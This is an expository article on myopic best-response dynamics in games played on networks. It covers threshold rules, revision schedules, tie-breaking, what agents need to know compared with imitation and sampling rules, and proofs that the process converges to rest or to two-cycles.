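# Myopic best-response dynamics on networks: who revises, how ties are broken and what each agent needs to know

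## Games on networks and the best-response rule

Myopic best response is a rule for how agents in a repeated game change their actions. The agents sit on the nodes of a graph, and each plays a game with its neighbours, the agents it shares a link with. From time to time, an agent looks at what its neighbours are doing and switches to the action that would give it the highest payoff if they all kept their current actions. The rule is called "myopic" because the agent does not consider whether its neighbours are about to switch too, or how they will respond to its own switch. Economists use the rule to study how conventions take hold, such as which side of the road people drive on. Physicists have used it mostly to study cooperation.

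As stated, the rule does not specify who revises and when, or what an agent does if two actions give the same payoff. Much depends on these details. On a path of four agents, the same starting point can lead to everyone playing one action, everyone playing the other, or an endless alternation, depending only on who revises when.

### One action against every neighbour

An agent picks one action, A or B, and plays it against all its neighbours at once, so if its neighbours play different actions, it must mismatch with some of them. Morris (2000) remarks in *Contagion*, a study of how an action spreads from a few agents to a whole population, that the restriction to one action makes the problem interesting. If agents could choose an action for each neighbour separately, every link would be its own two-player game and the shape of the network would not matter.

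Each link pays the agent one of four amounts:

| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | a | b |
| Agent plays B | c | d |

The agent's payoff is the sum over its links. Let k be its number of neighbours (its degree) and n the number of them who play A. Then action A pays an + b(k − n) in total and action B pays cn + d(k − n). Subtracting the second from the first gives (a − c)n − (d − b)(k − n). Collecting the terms in n turns this into the form in which Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, write it:

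payoff of A minus payoff of B = (a − b − c + d)n − (d − b)k

The difference is zero when the share of neighbours playing A, n/k, equals

threshold = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

If a − b − c + d is positive, A is the better action whenever the share is above the threshold. If it is negative, dividing by it flips the inequality, so A is better whenever the share is below the threshold. Averaging payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them would not change which action is better, since it divides both totals by the same k.

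So the four payoffs affect behaviour only through the threshold and the side of it on which A is the better choice. Morris therefore uses a simpler game in which matching on one action yields q, matching on the other yields 1 − q, and mismatching yields nothing. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) lets each agent have its own payoffs and rewrites the rule as a linear threshold model, in which a person joins in once enough others have. This kind of model goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978. The threshold is also the probability of playing A in the two-player game's randomised equilibrium, because an opponent who plays A with that probability leaves the agent indifferent between the two actions.

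### Coordination, anti-coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

The better action against a neighbour playing A depends on whether a exceeds c, and the better action against a neighbour playing B depends on whether d exceeds b. Ignoring equalities, there are four cases.

| Game | Payoffs | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | a > c and d > b | A if the share playing A is above the threshold |
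| Anti-coordination | c > a and b > d | A if the share playing A is below the threshold |
| B dominant (includes the prisoner's dilemma) | c > a and d > b | Always B |
| A dominant ("harmony game") | a > c and b > d | Always A |

In a coordination game, an agent does best by matching its opponent's action. If a = d and b = c, the threshold is one half and the agent simply follows the majority, but with other payoffs the threshold can be far from one half. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) gave students a stag hunt, a coordination game in which one action is safer and the other pays more if everybody takes it. The payoffs were a = 5, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 3, so the threshold is 2/3, and a player with five neighbours should choose A only if at least four of them do, even though a matched pair earns 5 each at A and only 3 each at B. Economists call an action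 risk dominant if it is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. A is risk dominant if its threshold is below one half, so in this stag hunt the risk-dominant action is B.

Anti-coordination games reward agents for acting differently from their neighbours. The usual example is the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a drift and each can shovel (A) or stay in the car (B). A driver does best when the other shovels alone and worst when nobody shovels, which gives c > a > b > d. *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, by Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, puts this game on a square grid where each agent has eight neighbours. With a threshold of 0.9, the switching point is 7.2 shovelling neighbours. Because the number of neighbours who shovel must be a whole number, an agent stops shovelling only if all eight shovel, and any threshold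 between 7/8 and 1 would produce the same behaviour. The level of cooperation in their simulations therefore moved in steps as they varied the payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where c > a > d > b, both terms of the payoff difference favour B, so B is the best response whatever the neighbours do. The threshold formula still gives a number unless its denominator is zero, but no share of neighbours can meet the resulting condition. With a = 3, b = 0 and d = 1, for example, A would be the best response only if the share of neighbours playing A were below −1 when c = 5, or above 2 when c = 3.5. (At c = 4 the denominator is zero.) Under the best-response rule, every agent therefore switches to B at its first chance to revise and stays there, so no network structure can sustain cooperation. This result need not hold under rules where agents imitate successful neighbours.

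### The rule in four parts

Written as an algorithm, one step of the process looks like this:

1. Draw who revises. Pick one agent at random, or let each agent revise with probability p independently of the others, or let everyone revise (p = 1). The rest keep their actions.
2. Observe the neighbours. Each revising agent counts how many of its k neighbours currently play A.
3. Compare payoffs. The agent works out an + b(k − n) and cn + d(k − n) and takes the action with the larger total.
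4. Break ties. If the totals are equal, the agent keeps its current action.

Agents who revise in the same step all respond to the state at the start of that step, so none of them sees what the others have just chosen.

Parts 2 and 3 hardly vary from one author to the next, but parts 1 and 4 do. Xia and colleagues and Cao and colleagues let one agent move at a time, and that agent keeps its current action in a tie. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, Blume (1993) has each agent revise at random times and break ties by choosing randomly among the best actions. In Morris's model everyone revises in every period, and ties go to one named action. *Myopic Best Response Replicates the Mean Curvature Flow* (2026) treats simultaneous revision as standard. The name "myopic best response" can also mislead, since *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked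 Social Dilemmas* (2026) applies it to the logit rule, under which the better action is more likely but never certain. A result that holds for one of these versions may fail for another, so it is worth checking parts 1 and 4 before carrying it over.

### Where the process can rest

An agent is discontented if some other action would give it a strictly higher payoff than its current one. A state with no discontented agent is called a resting state. It is a pure Nash equilibrium of the network game, because no agent can gain by changing its action alone. "Pure" means that no agent randomises between actions. Cao and colleagues note that pure Nash equilibria are exactly the states that the rule leaves unchanged, given that tied agents keep their current actions.

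Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review for physicists, that the equilibrium may involve randomised play. If every equilibrium of a game does, the best-response rule never settles. The smallest example has two agents linked only to each other, one that wants to match its neighbour and one that wants to differ. Whatever actions they choose, one of them would gain by switching. Even when the rule does reach an equilibrium, several agents could sometimes reach a better state by changing their actions together.

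Agents also need not all play the same action in a resting state. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) studies a coordination game with any number of actions, in which an agent gets a payoff of 1 for each neighbour playing the same action and 0 for each of the others. A state is an equilibrium if, for every agent, no other action is more common among its neighbours than its own. The network can therefore divide into groups playing different actions, with each agent having at least as many neighbours in its own group as in any other. For example, four agents in a row playing A, A, B, B are in equilibrium, although the middle two are indifferent between A and B because each has one neighbour playing A and one playing B.

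### A path of four agents

In the same row of four, A becomes the more rewarding action if a = 2, d = 1 and b = c = 0. These payoffs are three times those in Morris's stripped-down game with q = 1/3. The threshold is 1/(2 + 1), or one third. Each end agent has a single neighbour and copies it. Each middle agent has two neighbours and plays A if at least one of them does, since even with one neighbour on each action, A yields 2 and B yields 1. The share of neighbours playing A can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, never one third, so ties never arise. The only resting states are all A and all B, because in any mixed state some B-player is next to an A-player, so at least half of its neighbours play A and it would switch.

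In the starting state A B B B, two agents are discontented. Agent 1 earns nothing because its neighbour plays B, and would earn 1 by switching to B. Agent 2 earns 1 from its link with agent 3, and would earn 2 by switching to A to match agent 1.

Suppose agent 1 revises first. It switches to B, the only A is gone, and the process rests at B B B B.

Suppose instead that agent 2 revises first. The state becomes A A B B, and agent 1 now has no reason to switch. When agent 3 revises, it has one neighbour at A and switches. Agent 4 then follows, and the process rests at A A A A. If agent 4's turn comes before agent 3's, agent 4 stays at B and switches on a later turn, so the process still ends at A A A A.

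Agents 3 and 4 change nothing if they are drawn first, so when each step draws one agent at random, the outcome depends on whether agent 1 or agent 2 is drawn sooner, and the two are equally likely. The four agents earn 12 in total if all play A and 6 if all play B. Blume describes the same situation on a square grid where each agent has four neighbours. If a lone A-player's neighbours need only one example to follow, the probability that one of them switches to A before the lone player revises is 4/5.

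If everyone revises at once, neither ending comes about:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | B | B |
| 1 | B | A | B | B |
| 2 | A | B | A | B |
| 3 | B | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | A | B |

Step 4 repeats step 2, and the path alternates forever between A B A B and B A B A, as each agent switches to the action its neighbours are abandoning at the same moment. In both states every link joins an A to a B, so all four agents get a payoff of zero, although matching on either action would give them a positive payoff.

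### Where the rule comes from

Cournot described the rule in 1838, before game theory existed, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined two proprietors with identical springs who sell in the same market. Each takes the other's output as fixed and chooses the output that brings in the most income, then the other adjusts, and so on. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Each proprietor's best output is then half of 1 minus the other's output. If the first sells 0.5, the second sells 0.25, the first cuts back to 0.375, the second goes up to 0.3125, and both approach one third. Cournot described "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". He also saw that the two would earn more by jointly holding output down than by adjusting in this shortsighted way. But either could then gain for a while by changing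 his own output, before losing from the other's reaction. Cournot thought only a formal agreement could keep them at the lower output.

Classical game theory had little use for such a process because, as Szabó and Fáth observe, perfectly rational players can work out the equilibrium at once. Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) traces the revival of interest around 1990 to Foster and Young, to Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and to Young, whose agents follow simple adjustment rules and occasionally make mistakes. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. That suits a large market, but the choice of a text editor, Weidenholzer's example, depends more on the people one works with than on the population at large. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, therefore studied agents arranged on a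 circle with only a few neighbours each, and Blume studied agents on a grid. Both found that play tends towards the risk-dominant action. Morris then asked which results carry over from these regular networks to networks in general.

Physicists adopted best response later. Their work on games on grids started from Nowak and May's 1992 model, in which agents copy their best-earning neighbour, and for years most of it kept to imitation. In 2005, Sysi-Aho and colleagues replaced imitation with best response in an existing snowdrift model. Cooperation, which had died out in part of the parameter range under imitation, now survived throughout. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, extended the comparison to all four kinds of game in the table above and to many kinds of network. They also gave a technical reason for physicists' reluctance to use best response.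 For a large population, imitation leads to an ordinary differential equation, whereas best response jumps at the threshold and allows a range of rates of change at a tie, which makes it harder to analyse by hand. By 2026 the rule had become standard. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), an article on modelling and steering group decisions, lists it with imitation and noisy best response as one of the ordinary ways to let agents revise.

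## What an agent needs to know

To find its best response, an agent needs to know its own payoffs and how many of its neighbours currently play each action. With two actions, the only count it needs is n, the number of neighbours playing A, and it does not need all four payoffs. The equations in Sysi-Aho and colleagues show that only two differences matter: a − c, the gain from playing A rather than B against an A-player, and d − b, the gain from playing B rather than A against a B-player. In the students' stag hunt, these differences are 1 and 2. Raising a from 5 to 101 and c from 4 to 100 would greatly increase the agent's payoff from each A-playing neighbour without changing its behaviour. With m actions, the agent needs a count for each action and up to m² payoffs.

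An agent that knows its payoffs can sometimes work out how many of its neighbours play each action without observing them. In the game with a = 2, d = 1 and b = c = 0, a B-player with three neighbours who earns 2 must have two neighbours playing B and one playing A. In general, an A-player with k neighbours who earns a total of U can find the number n who play A by solving U = an + b(k − n), as long as a and b differ. This often fails with three or more actions, because different mixes of neighbours can produce the same total.

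The agent can ignore what its neighbours earn, what payoffs they face, what anyone did in earlier rounds and the network beyond its own links. *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) gives the example of people choosing a messaging app. Someone who follows the best-response rule counts their friends on each app and considers how much they themselves like its features. Their friends' tastes may differ, but matter only through the apps those friends have already chosen.

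Theorists often assume limited knowledge in one-shot network games too. In the version that *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games* describes, a player knows its own degree but not anyone else's. It has to guess how its neighbours will act, and knowing their degrees would help. A best responder sees its neighbours' actions, so it doesn't need their degrees, although whoever sets the revision probability may.

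*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) recounts Hart and Mas-Colell's result that no simple adaptive rule that ignores other agents' payoffs can guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Best response is one of these rules.

### When a count is not enough

Payoffs can differ from agent to agent without requiring any agent to know more, since each uses its own threshold. If payoffs vary from link to link, an agent needs to know which neighbours play A as well as how many. Xia and colleagues multiply the payoff from each link by a weight, which is 1 if the two agents are neighbours and 0 if they are not. If the weights could differ between neighbours, n would become the total weight of the A-playing neighbours and k the total weight of all the agent's links. An agent with links of weight 5, 1 and 1 and a threshold of one half would follow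 the first neighbour, whatever the other two did.

If each link has its own game, no single threshold for the number of neighbours playing A determines the best response. The agent has to use each link's payoffs, adding a − c for each neighbour who plays A and subtracting d − b for each who plays B. It plays A if the sum is positive. Suppose an agent earns 1 for matching a friend and 1 for differing from a rival. Its best response is A if the friend plays A and the rival plays B, but B if they swap actions, even though exactly one neighbour plays A in both cases.

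*Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* uses the fact that, in coordination games, an extra A-playing neighbour never turns an agent away from A. The example also lacks this property, because the rival's switch to A makes A less attractive to the agent. But the agent still needs no information from beyond its own links.

### What other rules need

Agents who imitate need to know others' payoffs. Roca and colleagues define two common imitation rules. Under imitate-the-best, an agent looks at all its neighbours and copies the one with the highest payoff, if that payoff is higher than its own. Under the replicator rule, it looks at one randomly chosen neighbour. If that neighbour earned more, the agent copies it with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by a constant large enough to keep the probability from exceeding 1.

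A neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, so imitation draws on information from two links away. For example, on a path of four agents with a = 2, d = 1 and b = c = 0, in the state A A B B, agent 2 earns 2 and agents 3 and 4 earn 1 each. Under imitate-the-best, agent 3 copies agent 2 and switches to A. If only agent 1 is changed, giving B A B B, agent 2 earns 0 and agent 3 stays at B. Under best response, agent 3 switches to A in both states, because half of its neighbours play A, which is above the threshold of one third.

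According to Xia and colleagues, a drawback of imitation is that agents must know how their neighbours' neighbours behave. This is true when payoffs are hidden, because an imitator then has to work out its neighbours' payoffs from their payoff tables and the actions of agents two links away. If payoffs are visible, the agent doesn't need this information. A shopkeeper who can see that the shop next door is doing well does not need to know who its customers are. The textbook chapter *The nxn game on a random network* describes an even less demanding version, in which the agent looks at the action and latest payoff of one random neighbour and copies the action if that payoff is higher than its own.

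Other rules rely on memory instead of observation. Under fictitious play, as Szabó and Fáth describe it, an agent responds to everything it has seen others play, so a neighbour who chose A in six rounds out of ten counts as 60% A. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the agent does not observe others. It repeats an action that earned at least a target amount and otherwise tries another.

| Rule | What the agent sees of others | What else it needs | Can it take up an action nobody plays? |
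|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Each neighbour's current action | Its own payoff table | Yes |
| Imitate-the-best | Every neighbour's action and payoff | Its own latest payoff | No |
| Replicator rule | One neighbour's action and payoff | Its own latest payoff and the scaling constant | No |
| Fictitious play | Each neighbour's action in every round | Its own payoff table and a record of past play | Yes |
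| Win-stay-lose-shift | Nothing, unless it copies its new action | Its own past payoffs and a target | Yes, if it picks from its own list |
| Best experienced payoff | Nothing | A list of actions and the payoff from trying each | Yes |

### Less to observe, more to work out

Best response needs fewer observations than imitation by Xia and colleagues' count, but Roca and colleagues consider mental effort and call it "the next step of sophistication" after imitation. An imitator can do well without understanding the game, because it only has to see that somebody else is earning more. A best responder must know what it would earn from an action it is not playing and may never have played. Szabó and Fáth add that, unlike an imitator, it must know how the other players' actions are distributed and what actions are open to it. They doubt that people know this much in complicated situations. Their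 doubt seems fair for something like adopting a new technology, where nobody knows in advance what it will earn, but less so for choosing a messaging app.

An agent that does not know its payoffs can learn them by experiment. *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez) studies the best-experienced-payoff rule, under which a revising agent tries each action once, each time against a newly drawn partner, and adopts the one that earned most, breaking ties at random. In the paper's example, a group of drones must settle on a radio channel. In the version with two channels, a pair on channel 1 earns 1 each, a pair on channel 2 earns 2 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing.

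Suppose 90% of the drones use channel 1 and any two can meet. Channel 1 earns 0.9 on average and channel 2 earns 0.2, so every best responder picks channel 1. An experimenting drone picks channel 2 whenever its trial of channel 2 finds a match, which has probability 0.1. It also picks channel 2 half the time when both trials fail, which adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. So 14.5% of revising drones choose channel 2, compared with the 10% already using it, and the better channel's share grows. Izquierdo and colleagues added a small chance (one in a thousand) of a random choice and calculated how long the switch to channel 2 takes. With 100 or more drones, it took fewer than 14 revisions per drone, on average, for at least 99% of them to reach channel 2. Their simulations on rings and other networks, where agents meet only their neighbours, also came close to the best outcome quickly.

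In this game, agents who know less do better, but trying each action only once can also mislead them. In a prisoner's dilemma with a = 3 and d = 1, an agent may try cooperation on a cooperator and defection on a defector. It then adopts cooperation, although defection would have earned more against either partner. *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015) cites an example by Sethi in which a rule of this kind leaves a large part of the population playing an action that is worse whatever others do. An agent that knows its own payoff table never switches to such an action.

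### Actions that nobody plays

Szabó and Fáth call a rule innovative if it can introduce an action that is absent from the population. Best response is innovative because the agent compares all its possible actions, including those it sees nobody using. Suppose every driver in a snowdrift game is shovelling. The first best responder to revise goes back to the car, because staying there while others shovel gives a higher payoff than shovelling with them (c > a). Imitators would all keep shovelling because they see no other action to copy, even though each could gain by stopping. A resting state under imitation therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium. Szabó and Fáth add that a finite population of imitators can drift into a uniform state by chance, and then nothing changes unless somebody experiments.

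With three actions, best response can produce an action that none of the agent's neighbours is playing, even when those neighbours disagree. Oyama and colleagues discuss a game of Young's with these payoffs:

| | Neighbour plays 1 | Neighbour plays 2 | Neighbour plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent plays 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If an agent has two neighbours, one playing 1 and the other playing 3, then action 1 earns 6, action 2 earns 10 and action 3 earns 8. The best response is the compromise, action 2, which an imitator would never choose because neither neighbour plays it.

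In a two-action coordination game, being innovative makes no difference once everyone plays the same action, because the missing action is not a best response when no neighbour plays it and so cannot return.

Best response is not always the more successful rule, either. In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) put imitators and best responders on the same grid and let successful agents pass on their revision rule to their neighbours. Both kinds of agent sometimes made mistakes. In snowdrift games, best responders took over for most payoff values because they settle into a checkerboard in which defectors have cooperators beside them. Imitators did better in stag hunts, where best responders cannot form such a pattern.

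The results were less tidy when working out their choice reduced best responders' payoffs. With a = 1, b = 0.8, d = 0 and a reduction of 0.1, imitators won at c = 1.15, best responders at 1.45, imitators again at 1.7 and best responders again at 1.9. It would be hard to guess from the payoffs alone which rule would survive.

### Agents who see only some of the others

Someone with hundreds of contacts is unlikely to check them all. Oyama and colleagues study agents who look at a few randomly chosen members of a large population and best-respond to that sample. In one of their examples, A earns 4 against A and nothing against B, while B earns 3 against A and slightly more than 3 against B. A is therefore the best response only if the share playing A is above a threshold of just over three quarters. If 90% of the population plays A, fully informed agents all choose A. An agent who sees only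 four others chooses A only if all four play it, because a single B-player brings the sample's share down to three quarters. The probability of seeing four A-players is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the share playing A falls. It also falls from any other starting share below 100%, and B takes over.

If agents had full information, whichever action had enough support at the start would have persisted. With small samples, the population moves quickly to B from almost any starting point. Oyama and colleagues calculate that it still moves to B if only 37% of revising agents take samples of four, however much the rest can see.

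Sampling adds random error, and it also changes the share of A-players an agent needs to see, because agents can only count whole neighbours. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), which lets agents take samples of different sizes, states that when matching on A pays u and matching on B pays 1, A is a best response if at least s/(u + 1) of the s sampled agents play it. With u = 1.5, the threshold is 40%, so an agent who samples two others needs to see one A-player, and an agent who samples three needs to see two. If 30% of the population plays A, no agent with full information would choose A, but 51% of those who sample two and 22% of those who sample three would.

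If an agent samples only one neighbour, the payoffs don't affect its choice, because the best response to a single observed neighbour in any coordination game is to copy it. The process is then the voter model. If all agents have the same degree, each action's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so an action that starts with 60% of agents still loses 40% of the time. *Global Majority Consensus by Local Majority Polling on Graphs of a Given Degree Sequence* (2012) contrasts this with agents who poll several neighbours and follow the majority, which is the best response to the sample if matching gives the same payoff on both actions.

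Polling a handful of neighbours can be enough for the initial majority to win. *Local majority dynamics on preferential attachment graphs* (Abdullah, Bode and Fountoulakis, 2015) proves this for networks that grow by adding agents who tend to link to agents with many links. Each agent starts with the less common action with a probability below one half, and all agents revise simultaneously at each step. If that probability is far enough below one half, the whole network almost certainly agrees on the majority action within a number of steps proportional to log log t, where t is the number of agents. With polls of five, the logarithms have base 5, and going from a million agents to a trillion raises log log t only from about 1.3 to 1.8.

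*Asynchronous 3-Majority Dynamics with Many Opinions* (2024) reports that Berenbrink and colleagues proved a result about agents who poll random members of the whole population about two options: adding one more person to each poll never makes a long wait for agreement more likely.

Imitators can also have a partial view. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a cooperator pays a cost to give each neighbour a benefit. It gives a formula for how large the benefit must be for a lone cooperator to have a better chance of taking over than a lone defector, when payoffs only weakly influence whom agents copy. For 100 agents with six neighbours each, who give their own payoff the same weight as each payoff they see, the formula gives a benefit of about 20 times the cost if they see two neighbours and about 9 times if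 they see all six. If they ignore their own payoff, the benefit must be about 6.7 times the cost however many neighbours they see, as long as they see at least two. For best responders, the number of visible neighbours makes no difference in this game, because defecting always gives a higher payoff.

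## When the process stops and when it cycles

On the path of four agents, one-at-a-time revision came to rest, while simultaneous revision alternated between two states forever. More generally, on any finite network where all agents play coordination games or all play anti-coordination games, one-at-a-time revision always ends in a resting state. Simultaneous revision always ends in either a resting state or an alternation between two states. Both proofs are short and show what can go wrong in other settings.

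### One agent at a time

So far the threshold has been a share of neighbours, but here it is easier to count them. Let t_i be agent i's threshold share multiplied by its degree. In a coordination game, the agent prefers A if more than t_i of its neighbours play A, and B if fewer do. Thresholds can differ from agent to agent. The potential of a state is

P = (number of links joining two A-players) − (sum of t_i over all A-players)

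Suppose agent i switches from B to A while n of its neighbours play A. This creates n new links between A-players and adds t_i to the sum, so P changes by n − t_i. In a coordination game, the agent switches to A only if n is above t_i, so P rises. A switch from A to B changes P by t_i − n, and the agent makes it only if n is below t_i, so P rises again. In an anti-coordination game, agents switch to A when n is below t_i and to B when n is above it, so every improving switch lowers P and −P is the potential.

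Because P always moves in the same direction, the process never returns to a state it has left. A finite network has finitely many states, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only when no agent is discontented.

On the path of four with a = 2, d = 1 and b = c = 0, the thresholds are 1/3 for the end agents and 2/3 for the middle ones. The starting state A B B B has P = −1/3. If agent 1 switches to B, P rises to 0 and the process stops at all B. If agent 2 switches to A first, P also rises to 0, then to 1/3 when agent 3 switches and to 1 when agent 4 does, and the process stops at all A. The process stops when no single switch raises P, even if P is below its maximum, as it is at all B.

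The potential also limits the number of switches. Since n is a whole number, each fractional threshold can be moved to the midpoint between the two nearest whole numbers, such as from 2/3 to 1/2, without changing behaviour. Each switch by an agent with a fractional threshold then changes P by at least 1/2. If t_i is a whole number, each of the agent's switches changes P by at least 1, because a tied agent stays put. In a network with L links, P cannot exceed L. It also cannot fall below −L, because the degrees of the A-players add up to twice the links among them plus their links to B-players, and no threshold exceeds its agent's degree. P therefore has a range of at most 2L, so there can be at most 4L switches.

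Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, use an equivalent potential for anti-coordination games and lower the limit on switches to 3L. The same limit applies to coordination games, whose potential differs only in sign. On the path of four the limit is nine switches, and the example needed at most three. Drawing agents at random takes longer because many draws pick an agent who is already content. If only one of N agents is discontented, finding that agent takes N draws on average, so the expected number of draws is at most 3LN.

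If all agents have the same payoffs, any symmetric two-action game has a potential, including the prisoner's dilemma. Hoefer and Suri (2011), in *Dynamics in Network Interaction Games*, use a version that adds a − c for each link between two A-players, d − b for each link between two B-players, and nothing for mixed links. With a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, each link between cooperators adds −2 and each link between defectors adds 1. The potential is therefore highest when everyone defects, although the agents then earn the least in total. A rising potential means that each switch helped the agent who made it, but the others may be worse off. Hoefer and Suri also let agents play a second game with everyone they are not linked to, since people may treat strangers differently from friends. The process still stops after at most (N + 1)(L + 1)² switches.

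Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, prove that the process reaches a resting state with probability 1 for every network and every mix of thresholds, as long as all agents coordinate or all anti-coordinate. With one agent moving at a time, it could fail to do so only if, from some point on, no discontented agent was ever drawn. The result also covers updates in which some agents revise together and others do not, which the next section discusses. They conclude that irregular networks, differing thresholds and partly simultaneous revision cannot cause endless cycling without something else, such as imitation or a mix of coordinating and anti-coordinating agents.

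The argument requires each agent to leave itself out of its count. Qiu and colleagues also consider agents who include their own current action. For example, a lone driver who counts their own car and always moves to the lane with fewer cars will change lanes forever. With such agents, deciding whether a resting state exists is NP-complete. A proposed resting state is easy to check, but no known method can quickly determine, for every large network, whether one exists. If these agents revise in a fixed order, the process can run through cycles whose length grows exponentially with the number of agents.

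### Everyone at once

Under simultaneous revision, P can fall. On the path of four, it goes from −1/3 to −2/3 to −1 and stays there. Each agent's switch would have raised P if the others had not switched, but switching at the same time cancels those gains.

The remedy is to define the same function over two successive steps. E(t) is the number of ordered pairs of neighbours (i, j) in which i plays A at step t and j played A at step t − 1, minus the sum of the thresholds of everyone playing A at step t, and minus the sum of the thresholds of everyone who played A at step t − 1.

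E(t) pairs the state at step t with the state at step t − 1, while E(t + 1) pairs it with the state at step t + 1. Because links run both ways, the pairs can be counted from either end, so an agent affects the difference E(t + 1) − E(t) only if its action at step t + 1 differs from its action at step t − 1. Suppose agent i plays B at step t − 1 and A at step t + 1, and let n be the number of its neighbours playing A at step t. Agent i then contributes n − t_i to the difference. This is positive because agent i chose A for step t + 1 in response to n, so n must be above t_i. An agent that goes from A to B contributes t_i − n, which is positive because it chose B in response to an n below t_i.

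So E never falls, and it rises whenever some agent acts differently from two steps earlier. Because E is bounded and each rise is at least 1/2 (again with thresholds at midpoints), it must eventually stop rising. From then on, every agent repeats its action from two steps before, so the network either stays in a resting state or alternates between two states.

Goles and Olivos published this theorem in French in 1981. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) gives their proof in English, and Haslegrave and Cannings, in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2018), note that Poljak and Sůra found the result independently. The theorem holds for any thresholds and any symmetric link weights, provided a tied agent always picks the same action. In an anti-coordination game all the signs flip, so E never rises and the conclusion is the same. For example, two linked agents who want to differ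 can both start at A and then switch back and forth together forever.

On the path of four, the function develops like this:

| Step | State | Pairs of A-players across this step and the last | Sum of their thresholds at both steps | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B A B B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A B A B | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B A B A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A B A B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

E does not rise between steps 3 and 4, and the state at step 4 is indeed the state at step 2.

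Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, prove the theorem for coordination games in a different way that makes it clearer why the number is two. They make two copies of every agent and put them in two rows. If i and j are neighbours, they link i's copy in each row to j's copy in the other row. The first row holds everyone's actions at even steps and the second row holds those at odd steps, and the rows take turns revising. There are no links within a row, so it makes no difference whether its members revise together or one after another. Simultaneous revision on the original network is therefore the same as one-at-a-time revision on the doubled network, and E is the potential P of the doubled network. That process must stop. If the two rows then hold different actions, the original network alternates between them.

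The doubled version of the path of four consists of two separate paths. One contains agents 1 and 3 at even steps and agents 2 and 4 at odd steps, and all of its copies settle on A. The other contains the remaining copies, which all settle on B. Once both paths have settled, each agent switches between A and B at every step and never matches its neighbours.

The doubled network has 2L links, so by the earlier limit the process takes at most about 6L steps. A network of N agents has fewer than N²/2 links, which fits Adam and colleagues' result that the time is at most a constant times N². They show that the process takes at most N steps on trees and on rings with an even number of agents. They also found that each agent on a ring has an action that, once played, it repeats every second step, whatever its neighbours do. In the example above, A is such an action for everyone. An agent who plays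 A gives its neighbours a reason to play A at the next step, and they give it a reason to play A at the step after.

The theorem also holds if agents count their own actions. A link from an agent to itself becomes an ordinary link between its two copies, so the lane-changing driver just alternates. Qiu and colleagues show that simultaneous anti-coordination games reach a resting state or an alternation within a number of steps proportional to L, whether or not agents count themselves.

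The same mathematics applies to networks of simplified neurons, which fire when their weighted input is above a threshold. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* derives the same two results for neurons with symmetric connections. Parallel updating leads to a cycle of at most two states, and sequential updating leads to a stationary state if no neuron is connected to itself. These results depend on the network being finite. Haslegrave and Cannings point out that an infinite network can have cycles of any length or never become periodic.

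### Conformists and nonconformists

These results can still hold when agents want to differ from their neighbours. If two agents each want to differ from the other, their link has a negative weight at both ends, so it is still symmetric. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) states the two-cycle theorem for networks that combine friendly and hostile links of this kind.

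A conformist linked to a nonconformist is another matter, because the first wants to match and the second wants to differ. The link has a positive weight at one end and a negative weight at the other, and a switch that raises the conformist's payoff lowers the nonconformist's. With just these two agents there is no resting state, as noted earlier. If both revise at once, they go through all four possible states:

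| Step | Conformist | Nonconformist | Who is discontented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | Nonconformist |
| 1 | A | B | Conformist |
| 2 | B | B | Nonconformist |
| 3 | B | A | Conformist |
| 4 | A | A | Nonconformist |

The cycle has length four, so the theorem fails. Having agents revise one at a time doesn't prevent the cycle, because exactly one agent is discontented in each state, so the process passes through the same states in the same order.

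Haslegrave and Cannings report an earlier result by Cannings for a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and some agents follow the majority of their neighbours while others follow the minority. When all agents revise simultaneously, the only possible cycle lengths are 1, 2 and 4. Length 4 requires equal numbers of both types, and the smallest such case is a linked pair with one agent of each type.

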